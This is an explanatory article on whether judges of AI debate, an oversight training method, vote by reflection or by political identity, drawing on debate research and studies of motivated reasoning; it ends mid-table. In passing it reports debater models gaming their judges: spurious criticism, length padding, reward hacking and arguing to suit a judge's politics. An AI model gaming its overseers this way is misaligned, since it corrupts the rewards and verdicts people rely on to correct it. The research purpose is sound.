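# Testing whether AI debate verdicts follow reflection or political identity

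## What AI debate is and why politics could decide a verdict

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a large language model (an LLM judge), and the side it picks is the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. The wider problem of supervising a system that may know more, or reason better, than its supervisor is called scalable oversight.

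Most debate experiments so far have used questions with known answers, such as maths problems, so researchers can check whether the judge was right. Questions about values and public policy have no agreed answer to check against. A judge may choose a side because its arguments were better, or because people who share the judge's politics usually take that side, and researchers can't tell which from the verdict alone.

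### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assign the sides instead.

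Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow the single line of argument on which the agents still disagree, without weighing every feature of both places, because a capable opponent will steer the debate towards the weakest point.

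AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent whose only goal is to win does best by being honest, because an equally able opponent gains by exposing any lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

They support the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

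- Working alone, H can settle only the questions in the class called P.
- If one agent supplies a supporting argument x for H to check, the test becomes ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts". This covers the larger class NP.
- With an opponent, the test becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is an x that H still accepts after every possible reply y.
- When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, best play on both sides settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

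So a weak judge could, in principle, supervise much stronger agents. But the theorem assumes a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes, which Irving and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It doesn't cover a judge who favours one political party's answer regardless of the arguments.

The bet can also fail because of "obfuscated arguments", a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified earlier and that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) describe in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated argument, and the debater on the right side cannot find a short rebuttal.

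To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. The consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time.

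### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment to test whether debate favors the honest side. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. With six random pixels and no debate, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The experimenters could check the judge's verdicts only because they already knew the correct digit for every image.

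*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the same check to people, in five experiments with 507 participants on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, before and after a debate or a consultancy. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly where it was (51.3% before, 48.8% after). LLM judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. This is some support for the bet with human judges, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It also comes from factual questions, on which the debaters can know more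 than the judge. Reviewing earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues (2026) note that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does. It is hard to say what that condition would mean for a question of value.

Researchers cannot compute a judge's accuracy without an answer key. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They therefore measured how often each debater won instead of the judge's accuracy. A win rate measures persuasion, and it rises just as much when a debater finds a better way to please the judge as when it finds a better reason.

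Policy questions usually involve both facts and values. Whether a city should change who answers emergency calls depends partly on facts that researchers can check, such as how often calls end in injury, and partly on how much weight to give to cost, safety or public order. Two judges could agree on every fact in the transcript and still reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this. They remark that a person could trust debate to tell cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt that it works on complex moral questions, and they ask whether arguments can move people away from wrong moral sentiments. Answering that requires deciding which sentiments are wrong, and in a dispute between two political camps, each would say the other's are.

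The first reason they give for worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest several remedies, including taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to judges who perform better, and instructing people to answer from knowledge rather than belief. A majority vote can cancel errors that point in different directions. It does much less to correct a shared political leaning, because a panel with more members from one camp will lean that way however many judges vote. Giving better judges more weight requires a way to identify them, and on a question of value, people dispute who the better judges are.

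### The verdict as a training reward

The 2018 proposal was to use debate to train AIs, not only to help people think, so a partisan verdict could affect more than one judge and one question. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observe in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that many readers who have heard of getting AIs to debate have missed that it is a training method.

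*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to play both sides of a debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) As Alice, the model solves a maths problem, and as Bob, it attacks the solution. A weaker LLM judge then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of statement that earned more reward, while the judge stays fixed. In a post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain that the developer afterwards keeps only Alice's first response and discards the rest of the exchange, so only the answering habits that the verdicts rewarded remain.

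Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If the human verdicts were partisan, an accurate predictor would reproduce that partisanship in far more debates than people had judged.

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to how much a developer should trust this process. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge's errors. Peak accuracy with debate training was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without an opponent, and it lasted as training continued. Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose in their debates, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious criticism, so the judges rejected more and more correct solutions.

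Both experiments used maths problems and LLM judges, so they offer only indirect evidence about politics. In one version of the instructions, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. By late in training he rarely did, because he was rewarded for attacking. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. If political appeals won debates, an instruction to avoid them would probably be no more effective.

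The researchers also noticed that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may stay much the same from question to question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Political loyalty would be a weakness of that kind, since a phrase that marks a debater as belonging to the judge's camp could help in a debate on policing and again in one on taxes. Debaters seem to use what they know about a judge even without training. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the models tended to pick the side that suited the judge's described outlook over the side they had favoured beforehand.

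Such a habit would also be hard to notice on a question of value. Kenton and colleagues detected reward hacking because they saw accuracy fall while reward rose. Without an answer key, a developer sees only the rising reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful LLM judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the right answer. That may work for qualities such as good writing. On a political question, the stronger judge could have political leanings too, and the two judges might agree only because they share them.

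### An invented example

The example in this section and its numbers are invented. Debater A argues that a city should send clinicians instead of police to mental-health emergency calls, and debater B argues that it should not. The judges are 200 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning people who all read the same transcript. Each judge states a view before the debate and gives a verdict after it.

| Judges (invented data) | Support for A before | Support for A after |
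|---|---|---|
| 200 left-leaning | 65% (130 judges) | 70% (140 judges) |
| 200 right-leaning | 35% (70 judges) | 40% (80 judges) |
| All 400 | 50% (200 judges) | 55% (220 judges) |

Debater A wins with 55% of the verdicts. Both groups moved five points towards A, so the partisan gap, the difference between the two groups in how often they pick a given side, stayed at 30 points. These are net figures, so the shift among left-leaning judges could mean that ten moved to A and none moved away, or that thirty moved to A while twenty moved away.

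If the verdicts set the reward as Kenton and colleagues describe, A receives 0.55 and B receives 0.45. For the same transcript, A would have received 0.70 if the developer had recruited only the left-leaning judges, and 0.40 with only the right-leaning judges. The choice of panel would therefore determine whether a model learns that "yes" or "no" is the winning answer.

Whether that is a fault depends on why the judges voted that way. Perhaps an argument about injuries during police calls persuaded some people in each group, and the remaining 30 points come from sincere differences over public order and public spending. Or perhaps most judges backed the answer they associate with their own political side, and would have backed the other answer if the two sides had swapped positions on the same facts. In that case, their verdicts would be identity-driven. The table is equally consistent with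 both explanations.

Researchers can test in several ways whether a verdict follows reflection or political identity. They can compare judges with different politics, change which political side a question favours, tell the debaters that the judge has a different identity, or remove political cues from the transcript and have it judged again. They can also count the identity appeals in the arguments, study the reasons judges give, ask the same judges again after a delay, or compare quick verdicts with the results of long deliberation. Most of these designs come from political psychology, and few researchers have tried them on AI debates about values.

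## How an identity-driven verdict differs from a disagreement about values or facts

Two judges who read the same debate and pick different sides may disagree for any of these reasons:

- They attach different importance to the outcomes, such as safety and cost.
- They held different beliefs about the facts before the debate, so the same evidence leaves them with different conclusions.
- At least one of them gave evidence more or less weight according to whether it suited their political group. Psychologists call this politically motivated reasoning.

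Take again the invented debate over sending clinicians to emergency calls, in which the partisan gap alone could not show the cause.

### Different beliefs before the debate

Suppose Nora, who leans left, and Paul, who leans right, both judge that debate. Part of it turns on a factual claim, that sending clinicians reduces injuries. Each judge starts with some confidence in the claim. Odds of 2:1 mean that a judge thinks the claim twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 67%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

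posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Nora starts with odds of 2:1 that the claim is true, and Paul with 1:2. Debater A describes a trial in another city, where injuries fell after clinicians took over the calls. Both judges think this result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so they multiply their odds by 3. Nora ends at 6:1, or 86%, and Paul ends at 3:2, or 60%. They are still 26 points apart, although both reasoned correctly from their starting odds.

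Now suppose Paul dislikes the trial's result because most people in his political camp oppose the policy, so he gives the trial a strength of only 1.2. His odds become 0.6:1, a probability of 37.5%.

| Judge (invented data) | Before | Strength given to the trial | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2:1 (67%) | 3 | 6:1 (86%) |
| Paul, weighing the trial as Nora does | 1:2 (33%) | 3 | 3:2 (60%) |
| Paul, discounting the trial | 1:2 (33%) | 1.2 | 3:5 (37.5%) |

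If Paul votes for A whenever he thinks the claim is more likely true than false, the discount changes his verdict. But he moved towards the claim in both cases, so a researcher who checked only which way he moved would miss the discount. Dividing his odds after the debate by his odds before it recovers the 1.2. This calculation requires precise reports of both probabilities and assumes Paul had not already heard about the trial.

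The figures of 86% and 60% come from an example in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) by Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on whether humans are the main cause of climate change. All six agree that it deserves a strength of 3. Before reading it, two of the Democrats and one of the Republicans think that humans probably are the cause. Afterwards all three Democrats think so, but still only one Republican does. The gap between the parties has doubled from 33 to 67 points, even though nobody has favoured their own side.

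Two things explain this. One Republican started at odds of 0.01:1, and tripling them only raises her probability from 1% to 3%. The other two already knew of the study before the experiment, so their starting beliefs took account of it, and counting it again would have been a mistake. The same could happen in AI debates on familiar policies. Many judges will have heard the main arguments before, so a judge who doesn't change her mind may be stubborn or may have learned nothing new.

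### Different weights on outcomes

Suppose instead that Nora and Paul both accept that clinicians would prevent 40 injuries a year and cost the city an extra $4 million a year. Nora thinks preventing an injury is worth up to $200,000 of public money, and Paul thinks it is worth up to $80,000. Nora therefore values the benefit at $8 million a year and votes for A, while Paul values it at $3.2 million and votes for B.

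Further evidence about injuries or costs will not help here, since the judges already agree on both. But A might still give Paul a reason to reconsider, for example by pointing out that Paul supports road-safety schemes that cost far more per injury prevented. If Paul then raised his figure, he would have changed his mind about values through reflection.

A judge's values also affect how sure of the facts they need to be. Suppose the policy will prevent either all 40 injuries or none. Nora should vote for A if she thinks the chance of success is above 50%, because half of the $8 million she would pay to prevent all 40 equals the cost. A judge who would pay $125,000 per injury prevented needs to be more than 80% sure. If both put the chance at 60%, they will vote differently, and someone who saw only their verdicts could easily conclude that they disagreed about the evidence.

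Some of the fiercest political disputes concern facts. Kahan notes that Americans argue less intensely over the justice of progressive taxation than over whether humans are warming the planet. He also finds it odd that beliefs about climate change and concealed handguns go together, since the evidence on one is unrelated to the evidence on the other. He considers politically motivated reasoning a very strong candidate to explain the pattern, though he acknowledges that researchers still debate it.

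### Kahan's test for politically motivated reasoning

Kahan's Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm combines a model of how people process evidence with a type of experiment for detecting politically motivated reasoning. In the model, a person who wants an accurate belief bases the likelihood ratio, which is the weight given to the evidence, on things that bear on the truth. A person engaged in politically motivated reasoning bases it on whether accepting the evidence would bring their beliefs closer to those of a group that matters to them. They usually do this unconsciously. Their goal, which Kahan calls identity protection, is to form beliefs that preserve their standing in the group.

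Kahan distinguishes identity-driven reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because group loyalty may also have shaped those earlier beliefs. But they lead to different predictions when the political meaning of evidence changes and a person's earlier beliefs do not. Kahan describes an experiment on geoengineering, a set of technologies that might limit warming without restricting commerce. People with pro-market views rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering. People with anti-market views found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter emission limits. Confirmation bias does not predict either change.

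To show politically motivated reasoning, Kahan argues, an experiment must show that people change the weight they give to one and the same piece of evidence when the experimenter changes which group it suits. He prefers designs with these features:

- Different people see each version. Someone who has just stated an opinion may deny being influenced so as not to look uninformed.
- Researchers sort people by political or cultural identity, and not by their prior belief on the question. This helps to rule out confirmation bias.
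- Researchers measure the weight that people give to the evidence. Changes of mind are an unreliable guide, since a person with a strong prior belief can weigh evidence fairly and still not switch sides.

A well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper lacks some of these features. The psychologists showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment summaries of studies on whether it deters crime, keeping the methods constant and changing only the results. People rated the studies as stronger when the results matched their views, and many said they had become more confident. Kahan thinks the design comes very close, but he objects that the same people gave their opinions before and after reading, and that the evidence of polarisation was self-reported.

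Kahan and colleagues showed people a film of a protest, telling some that the demonstrators opposed abortion and others that they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks who thought they were watching the same protest disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the demonstrators had blocked pedestrians. Viewers who shared an outlook but had heard different descriptions also disagreed. Since everyone saw the same film, this second disagreement came from what viewers thought the protest was about.

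Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, reports an experiment in which researchers altered the facts of statutory interpretation problems to provoke partisan answers. The changes swayed members of the public and law students, but not practising lawyers and judges, even though the lawyers and judges differed from one another in their cultural values. People can hold different values without letting them settle how they read a case. It is unclear whether AI debate could draw on similar professional habits, because Kahan expects them to protect people only within their own field.

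In a plain-language account of the paradigm, Kahan warns that many studies fall short of this standard because they show only that people kept their opinions after reading evidence against them, or that the parties did not converge. His preferred design changes which political side the evidence favours, but this can also change how well the evidence fits a person's prior beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that confounds of this general kind often undermine the inference that reasoning was politically motivated.

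All of these experiments predate AI debate, and they mostly concern factual disputes. A question of value has no correct likelihood ratio for judges to depart from. Researchers can still borrow the design by holding an argument constant, changing its political associations and checking whether judges find it equally good.

### Beliefs that came from group loyalty

Bayes' rule does not specify where prior odds come from. Paul's prior odds of 1:2 might reflect years of reading about policing, or years among people who praised only one kind of evidence. In the second case, even if he handles the debate faultlessly and gives the trial its full strength of 3, his old loyalty still affects the result.

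Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, argue that an identity-driven belief can be unjustified even when it is true. They imagine Tim, an impressionable student who grows up in a household that praises sound climate science. He correctly believes that humans are warming the planet, and he has good evidence, but he accepts that evidence because the people around him approve of it. In a household with the opposite attitude, he would have accepted the opposite view just as readily. Carter and McKenna think Tim has good reasons for his belief but does not properly base it on them.

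Their comparison case is Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses three pieces of evidence in an Italian cartographer's work, then finds the same evidence in a French cartographer's work and believes it. Her belief now has good support, but she holds it only because the cartographer was French. This thought experiment is close to Kahan's design, since the evidence stays the same while an irrelevant feature changes, and the conclusion changes with it. A debate judge can likewise pick the better-supported side for a bad reason, so even checking the verdict against an answer key would not show whether reflection produced it.

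One objection is that Tim is deferring to recognised authorities, which is usually sensible. Carter and McKenna reply that it matters why he defers to them. Thinking that someone is likely to be right is a good reason, but sharing their values is not, at least on factual questions. They also cite a survey by Kahan and two colleagues to argue that deferring to one's own side works badly in practice. In the survey, 78% of people on the left and 19% of people on the right thought most scientists agree that global temperatures are rising. Only 20% of the left and 37% of the right thought most scientists agree that there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste. The US National Academy of Sciences has reported a scientific consensus on both points, so the left was less likely to recognise the consensus on nuclear waste, and the right was less likely to recognise the one on warming.

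Someone could also defend Tim by saying that he relies on good evidence, unlike a racist juror who hears convincing testimony but convicts out of prejudice. Carter and McKenna answer that relying on good evidence is not enough if the person reached it incompetently, as Rae did.

Carter and McKenna extend the worry to people who have done nothing wrong. Diane believes in climate change because she finds the evidence good. Then she learns from research on motivated reasoning that people are poor judges of their own reasons, and she can no longer rule out that she reasons like Tim. On some philosophical theories, that doubt alone could leave her belief unjustified. Carter and McKenna do not insist on this. They grant that real beliefs have more complicated causes than Tim's, and say they aim to show that the problem is serious.

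Kahan gives a different reason not to treat identity-protective reasoning as a simple failure. An ordinary person's beliefs about the climate have practically no effect on the climate or on policy, but they can lose friends and support by disagreeing with their group. So reasoning this way may be rational for each individual, even though it is bad for everyone when most people do it. A volunteer judging one AI debate also has little at stake in getting the verdict right. Kahan cites a 2016 study by Khanna and Sood in which payment for correct answers reduced partisan bias among people who were good with numbers, but that remedy works only when the correct answers are known.

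### Reasonable distrust of a source

Discounting evidence is sometimes justified. If a source is right 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. If the source is right only 55% of the time, the ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2. So when Paul gives the trial a likelihood ratio of 1.2, he could be protecting his identity, or he could sincerely believe that the people who ran it are only slightly more reliable than chance.

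Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, thinks that researchers are often too quick to attribute partisan judgments to loyalty. People judge a source by its competence and its goodwill towards them, and they may take shared party membership as a sign of both. Millar cites an experiment by Druckman and colleagues that gave people a strong argument on one side of a policy and a weak one on the other. When parties weren't mentioned, opinions moved towards the strong argument. When people heard that their own party's members of Congress backed the weakly argued side and the other party's opposed it, opinions moved towards the weak argument. This could be loyalty, or people could be trying to be accurate and assuming that their own politicians know something they do not.

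When such beliefs turn out to be false, Millar thinks the error is giving too much weight to a shared party despite better sources being available. That seems right for many factual questions, but it is harder to apply to an AI debate, where a judge may have only the transcript and no outside way to check a debater's quotations.

A source's track record offers one way to separate distrust from loyalty. *Facts Over Partisanship*, an experimental study, reports that partisans who received feedback on how reliable different sources were began with a bias towards their own side but came to trust credible sources of either party. Paying them for accuracy made no difference to the learning, while greater uncertainty about a source's reliability undermined it. This suggests that at least some partisan distrust is an initial guess that people will correct. But people judging a dispute over values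 will rarely get such feedback.

### Values that came from the group

Some philosophers regard group membership as a legitimate guide. Rini argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017) that giving more credit to people on one's own side is not always a vice. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, reconstructs the reasoning that Rini and several others share. Political questions are too numerous and complicated for anyone to investigate them all, so people must rely on others. A party reflects its members' values, so members who trust each other are relying on people who would weigh the outcomes the same way. On that view, when Paul follows his party on emergency calls, he reaches the verdict he would have reached after proper study, but with less effort.

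Woodard accepts that this would often work if people chose parties to match their values, but she argues that they usually adjust their values to match their party. She cites Goren, who found that party identity influences core political values such as limited government, but not the reverse. Levendusky found that when people's party no longer matched their position on an issue, they changed the position in 53% of cases and the party in 28%. Another study by Goren and colleagues found that Republicans became less supportive of equal opportunity after learning that Democrats supported it. Most of this research comes from the United States, and Woodard cautions against assuming that it holds elsewhere.

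A defender can reply that everyone's values come from somewhere, and that a party is no worse a source of them than a family or a church. Woodard answers that people have other identities, such as religion, that probably track their values too, so she sees no obvious reason to prefer the party. She adds that politicians in a democracy are supposed to respond to what citizens want, which becomes circular if the politicians taught citizens to want it. Training an AI on partisan verdicts could create the same circularity, because the model would learn from judges what party leaders had taught the judges.

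Group membership involves more than following leaders, though. *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior*, a reply to the political scientists Achen and Bartels, argues that group politics depends on a shared grievance that politics might remedy. Suppose a police officer votes against sending clinicians because the plan would cut jobs in his department. He votes as a member of a group, but his reason concerns an effect of the policy, and he would probably vote the same way if the parties swapped positions. A judge who votes against the plan only because the other party proposed it has no reason based on the policy's effects.

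### What makes a verdict identity-driven

A verdict is identity-driven if it would change when the question's link to the judge's political group changed but the facts and values stayed the same. Paul's verdict is identity-driven if it would have been different had politicians on his side proposed sending clinicians and politicians on Nora's side opposed it, with the policy's effects and costs, and the beliefs and values Paul brought to the debate, unchanged.

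- If he still votes for B because he would not spend $100,000 to prevent an injury, the verdict follows from his values.
- If he still votes for B because he doubts the trial's methods, it follows from his beliefs about the facts.
- If he now gives the trial a strength of 3 instead of 1.2, reaches 60% and votes for A, his original verdict was identity-driven.

Under this definition, beliefs and values that Paul took from his group years ago count as his own, because the imagined change happens only when he judges the debate. Distrust based on a source's poor record would also remain after the change, since the record is a fact. Distrust based on a party label would not, even if Paul sincerely uses the label as a guide to accuracy. The definition is therefore somewhat wider than Kahan's idea of politically motivated reasoning, because it concerns what the verdict depends on, whatever the judge's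 motive.

An identity-driven verdict may still favour the better side, just as Tim's belief about the climate was true. Researchers cannot see how one judge would have voted on two versions of a question at once, so they randomly assign similar judges to different versions and compare how often each side wins.

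## Comparing the verdicts of left-leaning and right-leaning judges

The simplest way to test whether politics influences verdicts is to show the same debate to left-leaning and right-leaning judges and measure how much their verdicts differ. If researchers also vary the quality of the arguments, they can see whether each group responds to what the debaters say.

### Politics and argument quality in one regression

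In the invented debate over emergency calls, suppose researchers prepare two transcripts. In the strong version, debater A describes the trial in another city and answers B's objections. In the weak version, A leaves out the trial and ignores the objections. Each judge reads one version, which the researchers pick at random. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible values:

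log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1 L + β2 Q + β3 (L × Q)

Here p is the probability that a judge picks A, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. L is 1 for a left-leaning judge and 0 for a right-leaning one. Q stands for argument quality, and is 1 for the strong version and 0 for the weak one. The data determine the four coefficients:

- β0 is the log odds that a right-leaning judge picks A after reading the weak version.
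- β1 is how much higher the log odds are for a left-leaning judge who reads the same weak version.
- β2 is how much the strong version adds for a right-leaning judge.
- β3, the interaction, is how much more (or less) the strong version adds for a left-leaning judge.

Coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios, which are e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the coefficient. If β1 is 1.39, the odds ratio is 4, so a left-leaning judge's odds of picking A are four times a right-leaning judge's.

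| Pattern (invented data) | Weak version: left / right picking A | Strong version: left / right picking A | β1 | β2 | β3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups respond to quality | 50% / 20% | 70% / 40% | 1.39 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
| Neither group responds | 70% / 40% | 70% / 40% | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Only left-leaning judges respond | 50% / 40% | 70% / 40% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.85 |

Every row has the same 30-point gap on the strong version, so a researcher with only that transcript could not tell the patterns apart. Where both groups respond, each moves 20 points, but the interaction coefficient is still not exactly zero because going from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by more than going from 50% to 70% does. The percentages are therefore worth checking as well as the coefficients.

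If neither group responds, the verdicts may be identity-driven, but the judges may instead have settled values or have already heard A's best arguments. If only left-leaning judges respond, the result looks more like politically motivated reasoning, since good evidence changes verdicts only among the judges whose politics it suits. Even then, right-leaning judges may have become more confident in the policy without becoming confident enough to vote for it. The regression cannot settle whether a verdict is identity-driven, because it varies the arguments but not the policy's link to a political group.

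Measuring Q is harder when researchers haven't written the strong and weak versions themselves. Human raters may give higher scores to arguments that match their politics. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an LLM judge compared pairs of arguments and tended to rate those that went against the debating model's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If a researcher used those ratings as Q, the less persuasive arguments would tend to get higher scores.

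### The gap that existed before the debate

In the original invented example, support for A rose during the debate from 65% to 70% among left-leaning judges and from 35% to 40% among right-leaning judges. A regression of the final verdicts on politics alone gives a coefficient of 1.25, an odds ratio of 3.5. With 400 judges, this coefficient is about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The same regression on the judges' answers before the debate gives 1.24. The 30-point gap already existed then, so it is not evidence that the debate caused it.

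To estimate what the debate did, the researcher can put both answers from every judge into one regression and replace Q with T, which is 0 before the debate and 1 after it. The regression also needs a term for each judge, because two answers from one person are not independent. Leaving that term aside, the coefficients in the example are:

| Term | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1.24 | The gap that existed before the debate |
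| T | 0.21 | The movement of right-leaning judges towards A |
| L × T | 0.01 | The change in the gap |

The interaction of 0.01 is an odds ratio of about 1.015, which is practically no change.

Politics may have influenced the judges even if the gap between left and right did not change. Left-leaning judges may have changed their verdicts because A sounded like one of them, while right-leaning judges changed theirs because of the trial. The gap can also widen without political bias. In Kahan's example of six people reading a climate study, the gap between the parties doubled although everyone weighed the study fairly.

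Asking judges for their views before a debate may affect their later answers, as Kahan warned. Researchers can check for this by asking only half of the judges beforehand and comparing the two halves' final verdicts. They can also ask some judges twice without showing them a debate, to learn how much answers change on their own.

### Votes on Debate.org

Debate.org was a website where members argued in writing and other members voted on who did better. Durmus and Cardie (2018) collected 67,315 of its debates, 198,759 votes and information on 36,294 users for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*. Voters compared the debaters on conduct, spelling and grammar, sources, and how convincing their arguments were, with the last worth the most points. They could also record their own position before and after the debate. Many users listed their political and religious ideology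 on their profiles, along with their opinions on a set of controversial issues.

Durmus and Cardie tried to predict each voter's choice from the voter's beliefs, such as whether the voter and a debater shared an ideology. They also tried to predict it from features of the text, such as length, politeness, rhetorical questions, links and numbers. For political ideology, they took debates between a conservative and a liberal and predicted which side each conservative or liberal voter gave more points. For religious ideology, they took debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian, and included only voters who had changed their position.

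| Debates and voters | Always guessing the more common winner | Voter's beliefs | Text features | Both | Highest possible from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, conservative and liberal voters | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| All topics, conservative and liberal voters | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Religion, voters who changed position | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% |
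| All topics, voters who changed position | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% | 95.8% |

On political topics, whether a voter shared a debater's ideology predicted 80.4% of votes, so roughly four in five voters gave more points to the debater who shared their ideology. Text features predicted only 59.6%, and adding them to ideology raised accuracy by just over one percentage point. Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language.

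That comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because a model that sees only the text must predict the same winner for everyone who voted on a debate. Even a perfect text-only model would have been right on only 75.4% of the political votes. The text features were also crude. Counts of links and exclamation marks reveal little about whether an argument is sound, so the weak result for text doesn't show that argument quality is a poor predictor of votes.

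The results were different for voters who changed position. On religious topics, text features predicted their choices exactly as well as shared religion did. The difference may be partly because the political analysis included people who had agreed with one debater from the start, and shared ideology predicts very well who they were. The two analyses also differ in topic and in how they defined winning, so this explanation is only plausible.

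The 80.4% figure also does not separate loyalty from belief. Durmus and Cardie found that they could tell conservative users from liberal ones 92.4% of the time using only the users' opinions on the controversial issues. A conservative who sided with a conservative debater may have done so out of loyalty, or because they agreed about taxes. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, which would have made loyalty easier, and they were not randomly assigned to debates. An AI debater has no such profile, but its arguments may still sound liberal or conservative.

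Repeated votes by the same person can let researchers estimate that person's general leanings separately from the merits of any one debate. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) applies this approach to a larger collection of 78,000 Debate.org debates. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. For this analysis, the researchers kept only voters who had responded to at least ten debates, and they treated each side of a debate as a separate item. An AI debate study could do the same if each judge saw enough transcripts.

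### Mainstream and sceptical judges in AI debates

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate with judges who held opposing beliefs. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific articles had confirmed or contradicted. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued over three rounds that a claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy sessions, only one copy argued. Before and after each session, judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were.

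The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 took part in consultancy, which produced 448 usable sessions. The researchers then invited 51 of them to the debates, which produced another 448.

| Judges and condition | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
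|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
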